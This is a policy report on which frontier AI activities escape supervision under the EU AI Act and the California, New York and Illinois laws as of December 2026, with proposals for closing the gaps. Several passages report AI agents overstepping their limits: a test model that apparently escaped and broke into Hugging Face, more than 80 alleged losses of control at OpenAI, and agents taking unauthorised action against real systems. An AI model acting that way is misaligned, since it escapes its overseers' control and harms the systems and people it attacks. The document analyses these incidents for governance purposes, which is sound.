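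No fine, order or formal finding from these inquiries was public by early December. A finding that the Act covered the July incident would give developers their first official answer about internal models, though they could challenge it in court.

### The states turn to older laws

A coalition of 15 US states demanded transparency from OpenAI and told it to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, all without waiting for a clearer AI law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model escaped from a test and was never meant for release, so the coalition's wording may overstate what the company chose to do.

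Bonta had more leverage than most of these officials. When he allowed OpenAI to reorganise in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review its models' safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He opened an investigation and then issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

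On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state accuses the company of recklessly failing to stop its agents and of deceiving the public about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state says it received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

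These are allegations, and the count may include minor failures. But the business practices law concerns how a company behaves, so the suit does not have to depend on whether OpenAI put the prototype on the market. The suit could also give California's lawyers access to records that SB 53 does not require developers to hand over, but only after the harm has occurred and through litigation that may take years.

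## Which frontier AI activities escape supervision, December 2026

OpenAI's prototype fell outside most AI rules because the company had never sold it. Models sold to the public can also lack an effective supervisor, depending on who made them, how much computing went into them, how they reach users and what customers do with them. Five hypothetical developers show how the EU's AI Act and the three American state laws treat these differences.

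### Five developers under four laws

All five work with general-purpose models. The foreign lab and the defence contractor each used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year, so thresholds do not affect their cases. The contractor has engineers in all three states and supplies only the Pentagon and one EU government. The other four have users in the EU and in all three states. The entries for New York and Illinois show the position once all the main duties have started, which will not happen until 2028.

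| Invented developer | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns $200 million | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Firm that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and earns $2 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign lab that releases its weights and has no EU or US office | Partly covered | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
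| Firm that only modifies other companies' models | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Contractor that builds only for defence | Disputed | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |

"Covered" means the main safety duties apply and officials can realistically penalise a breach. "Partly covered" means only some duties apply, or officials would struggle to enforce them.

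The AI Act has no revenue test, so the lab with $200 million in revenue has the same duties as a much larger company. In the three states, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has only the basic publishing and reporting duties and does not face the main fines. Under California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its safety staff can sue if the lab retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and the court may award legal fees.

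The revenue test also lags, because it is based on the previous calendar year. If the lab's revenue jumped to $3 billion in 2027, the lab would not become a large developer until January 2028. A subsidiary of a rich company gets no such delay, because the laws combine the revenue of affiliated companies.

The firm with $2 billion in revenue has a model at five times the EU's threshold for possible systemic risk but only half the states' threshold. Its revenue makes no difference because the states' revenue test applies only to frontier developers.

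None of the three states treats a firm as a frontier developer merely for adapting someone else's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. California counts both amounts, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is enough to make the result a frontier model. But the state defines a frontier developer as someone who used enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company did. Read literally, the act would cover a frontier model that has no frontier developer, though a court might attribute the full amount to the second company. In the EU, the first company would have the duties for models with possible systemic risk, and national authorities would supervise any product the second one sold.

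State frontier laws leave some risks unsupervised even at developers they fully cover. The EU's rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, as CSIS notes, while the state laws focus on mass casualties and damage above $1 billion. A company that secretly used its model to sway an election would normally have nothing to report under the state laws.

### Defence and intelligence work in Europe

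Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, preserves member states' powers over national security and any area outside EU law. It also excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company.

The word "exclusively" matters to companies with both civilian and military customers. If a company sells a program that analyses drone images to farmers and an army, it must follow the AI Act because of its civilian sales, but the army's use is exempt. This holds even if the army modifies the program, according to the end of Recital 24 in the copy published by the data protection consultancy DATUREX.

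The contractor's position is disputed because the exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. The product the contractor builds for the ministry is an excluded system, but the AI Office could argue that the model inside it is still subject to the duties for models with possible systemic risk. The contractor would answer that a model made for one defence ministry lies outside EU law, and perhaps that the model never reached the market. The contractor probably has the better argument, because a court would hesitate to let the AI Office examine a weapons programme through rules written for commercial models. A company that also sells its model to the public could not argue this, so its model would stay under supervision even though the ministry's use of it would not.

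Officials may also disagree about what counts as national security. The AI Act covers ordinary policing, which belongs to public security. If a domestic intelligence service identified a bombing suspect by facial recognition and passed the name to the police, its work could count as either national or public security. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a Verfassungsblog commentary, argues that the distinction is hard to apply and that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law, including *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned telecoms data kept for security purposes. A future ruling could narrow the exception.

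Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows that lawmakers justified the military exclusion partly by calling public international law the more appropriate framework. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which all EU member states have joined, requires a government to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but the government carries out the check itself and need not publish the result. The check also has a different purpose from a frontier safety test, which might examine whether a model hides its behaviour from its developer. National surveillance laws govern intelligence services, and parliamentary committees and watchdogs oversee them, but few of these bodies have staff who can evaluate a frontier model.

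Outsiders can't tell how well these arrangements work. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) left defence out of their survey, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, and researchers can't distinguish a secret rule from no rule. They found similar exclusions elsewhere, including in South Korea's AI law.

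The AI Act's defence exclusion does not always create a jurisdictional gap, because a government has legal power over its own army and may have the experts to exercise it. A gap is more likely when a company in one member state builds AI for another country's forces, because the customer is abroad and the company's own government may have checked only the export licence.

### Defence and intelligence work in the United States

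All three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws also limit "person", and therefore "developer", to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under either law. The Constitution would in any case stop a state from regulating federal operations directly.

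A private contractor is still a frontier developer. Its safety framework need not cover harm from lawful military operations, but it must cover theft of the model's weights and loss of control during development. The contractor can redact its published documents to protect national security. If its federal contract forbids revealing that the model exists, California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract. New York's law has no such exception, so the contractor would have to rely on redactions or argue that federal law overrides the state's.

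No US federal statute gives a civilian regulator power over military or intelligence AI. Military and intelligence agencies follow their own directives, and congressional committees and inspectors general oversee them, often in secret. For instance, a directive that the Pentagon revised in 2023, and can revise again, called for senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

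The Pentagon has more practical power over a contractor than any state regulator does, because it can demand tests and refuse to buy a model that fails them. But it also wants the model's capabilities, so the officials who judge whether a model is safe enough work for the organisation that gains most from using it.

### Why released weights weaken control over sales

Regulators usually control foreign companies by threatening their sales. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so few companies with paying customers would stop selling there. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse, correct faults or switch the model off.

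A lab that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the lab may earn nothing from it, so a ban on sales is a weak threat. If the European Commission ordered a recall, the lab could take down its download page but not delete copies people already had.

The AI Act legally covers the foreign lab. INNOQ's *Article 2* sets out that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a free download can count. Yew and colleagues describe the Act's exemptions for open-source developers, which lawmakers included to encourage research and innovation, but these exemptions do not remove the main duties for models with possible systemic risk. The lab would therefore have those duties and would also have to appoint an EU representative. If it ignored these obligations, the AI Office would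 probably find no assets in Europe to seize, the same problem national regulators had with Clearview AI.

The three states define deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights qualifies. New York's law also covers a model that operates partly in the state, which would happen once someone there ran a copy. But an American court cannot hear a case unless the defendant has a sufficient connection to the state. A lab that put files on the internet and did nothing aimed at New Yorkers could argue that it had no such connection. Its duties are therefore disputed, even though the wording of the statutes covers it.

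The problem grows when someone changes the weights. A start-up in Ohio could take the foreign lab's model, cheaply train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and offer the result to Californians. California officials would then have nobody to hold responsible under SB 53, because the lab is beyond their reach and the start-up is not a frontier developer.

Regulators can still put pressure on the hosting platforms that distribute many of the weights and the cloud providers that run many of the copies, some of which have offices and assets in the EU or the United States. Berlin's data protection commissioner similarly asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app. Some open-weight developers also sell access to their models, so they have customers to lose. Outside researchers can test published weights without the developer's permission, which they cannot do with an internal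 prototype.

### Capable models below the threshold

A compute threshold lets a developer work out before training whether a law will apply. California wants to keep this advantage, so when its Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider how early developers can tell whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this.

However, the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computing needed to reproduce it halves every year. After two years, a developer would need only 10²⁶ FLOP. The state laws apply only above that figure, so a new developer could match the old model without becoming a frontier developer. At the same rate, the EU's threshold would still cover such a model for about another three years. The true rate is uncertain, and a faster one would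 bring these dates forward.

A model's design can matter even more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token. By the usual estimate, training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If only 40 billion of those parameters were active at a time, training would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the EU's threshold and the states'. The second model would probably be less capable, but the difference in ability could be much smaller than the difference in compute. Users can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

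Using published estimates, Schwab and colleagues found that neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the states' threshold, by 30 July 2026. On those estimates, neither had duties under California's law, however many Californians used its models. Mistral is under some supervision in Europe because it has signed the EU's whole Code of Practice. These examples show that established developers can stay below the threshold, but not that their models could cause a catastrophe.

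California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation might then be necessary. The law currently encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

Yew and colleagues draw a parallel with genetically modified crops. When the EU began regulating them, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. A rule that depends on a technique can miss the same product made in another way. But AI developers would train more efficiently even without a law, because it saves money, so many models will drop below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid regulation.

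### Places without a frontier law

The other 47 US states have no such law, but their residents benefit from the three that exist. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls these laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same systems across the country. A Texan can read the safety framework a company publishes for California, but Texas officials receive no incident reports unless another government or the company shares them.

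Most other countries are in a similar position. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 of what they call AI middle powers, jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. The 20 are the EU and 19 countries, including France and Germany. The study looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

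Sixteen of the twenty had rules or proposals in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Most of the binding ones applied to someone other than the model's developer. These jurisdictions show how varied the alternatives are:

| Jurisdiction | Binding duty on developers to assess or test models | Other supervision |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Voluntary incident reporting by financial companies |
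| United Kingdom | None | State institute tests models that companies submit |
| Japan | None | Ministry guidance and conditions on government purchases |
| Canada | None | State evaluation institute and a voluntary code |
| Brazil | None; a bill has been pending since 2023 | Binding rules on AI in courts and elections |
| South Africa | None | None; the government withdrew a draft policy in April 2026 |

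South Korea, like the EU, is best treated as imposing a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Schwab and colleagues list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty in their detailed findings, although their abstract states that none exists outside the EU. The South Korean law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, and they found no binding duty in force outside the EU that required a model's developer to report one.

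Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise in evaluating AI models, but it has no statutory mandate and cannot make developers change them. In July 2026 it reported 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the survey with a body that evaluates models, only the EU had one that could act on its findings.

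The survey's categories come largely from the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so the EU was bound to score well, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. The survey also covers written rules, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", which suggests that Japan's voluntary rules are stronger than they look.

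How much foreign rules protect people in these countries depends on what the rules require. A developer that makes its model safer for Europe will probably sell the same model in Peru, but it can easily share more documents with European officials than with Peruvian ones. If the model causes harm in Peru, officials there may have no report and no legal way to demand one.

### Which gaps matter most

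The table ranks the gaps by how much harm they could allow and how strong the evidence is that the activity is happening now. It includes models used only inside companies, where the best evidence comes from the incidents of summer 2026. The ranking is a judgement and could change quickly.

| Rank | Activity | Possible danger | Evidence that it exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use of unreleased models inside companies | Very high, as these are often the most capable models | Strong: test models broke into real systems |
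| 2 | Release of weights by developers out of regulators' reach, and modified copies | High, as nobody can recall the copies | Strong for releases, weak for catastrophic harm |
| 3 | Military and intelligence use | Very high, as it can involve lethal force | Good for use, weak for its safety because of secrecy |
| 4 | Capable models below the states' threshold | Moderate but rising | Good for the models, weak for catastrophic danger |
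| 5 | Frontier training by labs with low revenue | High, but some duties apply | Limited |
| 6 | Frontier training in countries without a frontier law | High | Weak: the surveyed countries host no frontier developer |

Military use would rank first on danger alone, because armed forces can ask for models with fewer restrictions and mistakes can kill people immediately. It ranks third because at least one government has legal power over most of it, and because secrecy hides whatever problems there are. That secrecy also means the lack of known incidents shouldn't be taken as reassuring.

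Countries without frontier AI laws rank last because developers have shown little sign of moving there to escape safety rules. Chinese companies have trained models in Southeast Asia, but they went there to get chips. If a frontier developer moved its training to a country with no rules and no evaluators, this gap should rank much higher.

### What other laws can still do

Defenders of narrow AI laws can fairly reply that other laws still apply to all of these activities. California and New York both wrote into their acts that the new duties add to existing law instead of replacing it.

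People harmed by a model can sue its developer or the company that used it. A revised EU directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for certain damage caused by defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. The risk of paying damages encourages companies to be careful even if no regulator supervises them, but this incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. A lab with $200 million in revenue could not pay for a $10 billion catastrophe, and victims would struggle to collect anything from a foreign lab with no local assets.

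Legislators and courts can also limit liability. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol (Illinois General Assembly). Ordinary carelessness would not make these developers liable. The Supreme Court already gave military contractors a defence against some lawsuits over faulty designs in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor warned it of dangers the contractor knew about.

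Criminal law works best against people who misuse a model. Someone who carries out a cyberattack with modified open weights commits a crime however little computing power went into the model. Criminal law works less well when a model breaks into a system without anyone intending it to, because most serious hacking offences require a guilty state of mind.

Export controls can stop a transfer before harm occurs, as the US government showed when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. They are less useful against open weights, because US export rules have generally not applied to software that anyone can freely download.

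Contracts can also set limits in advance. For example, a cloud provider can forbid dangerous uses of its computers. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce its terms, and they may prefer to settle a problem quietly.

These laws reduce the harm the gaps could cause, but most are enforced too late to replace a supervisor. California, for example, sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

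## Proposals for closing the gaps, 2023 to 2026

Lawsuits over AI usually come after the harm, so most proposals for closing the gaps would give some authority an earlier warning, a clearer duty to act, or both. Some would require changing only one statute, while the most ambitious would create an international organisation.

### A federal floor that states can also enforce

Under a federal floor, Congress would set minimum duties for frontier developers nationwide and give a federal agency the power to test their models. States could demand more, and their attorneys general could sue over breaches of the federal duties. If a developer in Austin hid a serious incident and the agency did nothing, the Texas attorney general could sue even though Texas has no frontier law.

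A federal floor would help the 47 states without such a law and put testing expertise and legal power in one agency. Developers would gain less from a lenient federal regulator, because state officials could still act. States could not do this with national banks' mortgages after 2004.

A federal floor would not let US authorities reach a foreign lab's assets, and Congress would probably exempt the armed forces from it. If the law used a compute threshold, it would not cover capable models trained with less compute.

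The main objection is cost, since fifty attorneys general might interpret the same duty differently. Congress could limit the problem by making states accept the federal report and letting the agency join state lawsuits. A floor would at least let states keep experimenting, which a ceiling would stop. Illinois, for example, could continue testing whether mandatory outside audits work.

### A default supervisor

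When two authorities each think the other is responsible, a law can name a default supervisor, which must oversee the activity until another authority accepts responsibility in writing. If the FDA had been the default supervisor of pharmacies that shipped drugs across state lines, it could not have left the New England Compounding Center to Massachusetts unless the state had expressly accepted responsibility for the company's interstate business as well as its local business.

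The EU could use the same rule where a member state has not appointed an authority under the AI Act. The AI Office would handle complaints about banned systems there until the government appointed one. In a case like OpenAI's in Italy, the Italian regulator would keep responsibility for the company's earlier conduct until the Irish regulator agreed to take it over.

A default supervisor removes doubt about who is responsible, but it does not create legal powers or staff. The AI Office's 36 model evaluators would have more work. Other authorities might refuse difficult cases, which would make the default permanent and leave companies with only one regulator to win over. Publishing each transfer would at least let outsiders see which authority had accepted which case.

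### Joint teams with a power to take over

Cases can also stall even when everyone knows which authority is responsible. A joint team would bring together officials from the home authority, where the company has its legal base, and host authorities, where people use its products. They would share one file and work to a deadline. If the home authority missed the deadline, a host authority or a central body could take over the case.

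Euro area banking already works partly this way. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks through teams that include national officials, and it can take over the supervision of a smaller bank. Data protection law sets deadlines and lets a board overrule a draft decision, but the board cannot rule until there is a draft. A takeover clause in the AI Act would let Spanish officials investigate a chatbot's effects in Spain when the AI Office had no staff available.

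Takeover powers would be much harder to arrange across the Atlantic. Neither California nor the EU can let the other's officials use its enforcement powers without new legislation, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. A joint team also cannot help if none of its members has authority over the activity, as may be the case with an unreleased prototype in Europe.

Companies might object to answering several governments at once, although one shared file should cost them less than separate investigations. A more serious risk is that officials would close difficult cases early to meet the deadline. More people would also see a developer's security arrangements, so a host authority with weak computer security could become a target for thieves.

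### Sharing incident reports

Sharing reports needs less legal change. A developer could send one report to the AI Office, the three American states and CAISI, the federal testing body. Each would then learn of accidents reported under the others' rules.

Differing definitions make it harder for jurisdictions to use each other's incident reports. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and found that the two laws differ in the kinds of harm they cover. California's "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. EU officials who received a Californian report could not assume that the same event was reportable in the EU, or that few reports in California meant few incidents elsewhere.

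Gomez and colleagues also found no way to report related incidents together when each is too small to report alone, and no duty to report near misses. Either gap could matter more than the speed of reporting. California alleges many losses of control at OpenAI. If each was minor, officials might have learned little from a report on any one of them, but they would have seen a pattern in a report on all of them.

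A common reporting form could begin with facts every authority needs, such as the date, the model and what it did, and leave legal classification to each recipient. Governments would still need to protect what they shared, since a detailed report on an unfixed software flaw could help an attacker. They could send a short alert first and the technical details once the flaw is fixed. Developers may also write less if they expect several prosecutors to read the report. Sharing information helps only if at least one recipient has the power to act on it.

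### Reporting by computing providers

Officials could also learn about models from computing providers, which California's failed SB 1047 would have regulated. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested licences for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, protect frontier models from theft, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report any customer training a frontier model.

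One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training if it runs at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. If the limit were 1,000 chips, a site with that many H100s would reach roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, the EU's threshold for possible systemic risk, 10²⁵, in about ten months, and the American states' threshold, 10²⁶, in about eight years. A government concerned only with models that reach the states' threshold could set the limit at 10,000 H100s. This would exempt many smaller operators and still cover any single site that could train such a model within nine months. Newer chips are faster, so the limit would have to be set in computing power instead of number of chips.

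Reports from compute providers would be most useful for models that a developer never releases, because training them still requires chips. The reports would not help when someone modifies a published model using little compute. A company with its own data centre would be reporting on itself. A developer could also split its training between several providers, though a regulator that received all their reports might notice.

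Customers can fairly object that a provider required to describe their work could reveal their plans to competitors. A provider may need to report only who rented chips, how many, and for how long. But officials might not be able to tell from that whether the customer was training a new model or running an old one. If only a few countries required such reports, developers could rent chips in other countries.

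### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues wanted to stop companies from escaping to countries with weaker rules. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, while each country's own regulator dealt with its companies. The plan has five steps:

1. Governments with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries do the same.
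2. Willing countries create the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with the national regulators.
3. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them, and certifies the countries that pass.
4. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.
5. In a stricter version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

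The standards could leave countries some choice of method. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which each country would license data centres, developers and models, with 10²⁴ FLOP as an example threshold for models. A developer would have to tell its regulator about the training method, data and hardware before creating a model. The rule would therefore cover internal models, which the AI Act may not cover.

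The plan borrows from three international bodies that check governments:

| Body | What it checks | What can happen to a country that fails |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well the country oversees aviation safety | The United States and others can ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether the country applies the shipping standards | Other countries can detain its ships or keep them out of port |
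| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Laws against money laundering, and whether they work | The FATF puts it on a public "grey" or "black" list |

None of the three organizations needs to punish anyone itself. ICAO publishes its findings on a country, and other governments decide whether that country's aircraft may land. Trager and colleagues report that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold, and that compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. The aviation figures do not show how much of the fall was due to ICAO and how much to better aircraft. Compliance with the FATF's rules is easier to measure than money laundering, whose true extent nobody knows, a difficulty the paper acknowledges.

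Access to markets would be the main incentive. If Malaysia had no certificate, a developer that trained a model in a Johor data centre could not sell products based on it to members, and members would not supply the data centre with new chips. Malaysia could obtain a certificate without building a large agency, because the IAIO would monitor companies on its behalf and leave penalties to the Malaysian government. Trager and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims.

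The fifth step is meant to solve a common problem with international agreements, where every member would rather another face the political consequences of punishing a violator. If each country's law already blocked trade with uncertified countries, the restriction would apply unless officials acted to avoid enforcing it.

### If a major power stays out

Trager and colleagues concede that the stricter version could unravel if an important market left. A few departures might lead to others, leaving only voluntary restrictions or no agreement at all.

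The problem is worse if the absent country makes the best models. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American AI or exempt it. Few governments would go without American AI for long, and if they exempted it, every other country would see that a large enough AI industry did not need a certificate. Members might have leverage through chips, since Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that advanced chip factories need. But Washington could retaliate, and most members would depend on American cloud services.

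Even if the United States were willing to take part, it might fail the test, because it has no federal frontier AI law and the three state laws do not license models. The IAIO would judge the country as a whole, so California could not get its own certificate and would suffer from Congress's inaction. The EU would be easier to certify for models, because the AI Office supervises them for all 27 countries, but the IAIO would surely ask about the office's staffing.

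A smaller group of countries could start without the major powers. Trager and colleagues think its members could agree faster and would trust one another with more information, but that the group would have less legitimacy elsewhere. It could at least develop common tests, though it could do little about the most capable models if their developers' governments had not joined.

### Software at the border, secrecy and capture

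A copy of a model can cross a border unseen, unlike an aircraft, which has to land somewhere. Customs officers could not easily tell whether a foreign carmaker had used an uncertified country's model to design a part, or whether an engineer had downloaded free weights. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to work for software. Certification would therefore work best against companies that sell AI openly and least well against published weights. It would not cover military AI, which the proposal leaves to separate agreements.

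Governments would also worry about exposing their companies' secrets. Under the plan, each country's own officials would inspect its leading laboratories, so foreign inspectors would not see how those laboratories train their models. But secrets could still be exposed when the IAIO writes standards, because setting a sensible compute threshold may require knowing about a developer's latest efficiency improvement. The paper suggests following the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff see intelligence from its members. Even then, according to the paper, some governments would probably withhold information.

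A single international body could also come under the control of a few companies or governments. Most of the people who understand frontier models well enough to write standards work for the developers. Trager and colleagues want civil society and countries without frontier developers on the board. They also consider reserving places for the countries with the most advanced industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, to persuade them to join. Reserved places would give the most influence to the governments with the most to lose from strict rules.

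A minimum standard would leave members free to try stricter ones. Some might also run their own checks on foreign regulators, as the United States does in aviation despite ICAO's audits. These checks would duplicate work but provide a second opinion if the IAIO certified a country too easily.

### The Paris Call

No body like the IAIO existed in December 2026. The nearest thing to a club was the group of governments and companies that signed the Paris Call declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says others could still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Neither list includes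 the United States, China, Google, Meta or the EU as a body, although EU members France, Finland and the Netherlands signed.

In the most specific promise, developers committed to having a way to stop their models "including during training and internal use", which addresses the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories only recognised "the value" of aligning their incident classifications, sharing timely information about incidents, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

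The declaration has no deadlines, inspectors or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. But the signatories also agreed to publish evaluation findings in a standard format, and if they do, outsiders will be able to compare developers more easily.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, have made a separate arrangement. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York in September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according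 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The agreement may help with military AI, which most other proposals leave out.

Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November. The new American restrictions on remote access to chips took effect the same day.

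Two days before that meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Mistrust is another obstacle, as Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A government that admits to losing control of a model also reveals to its rival how capable that model is.

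The channel also depends on what each government knows. No federal AI law requires American developers to report incidents to the US government. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended to connect the break-in to its own test, so even a working channel would have carried no useful warning before then.
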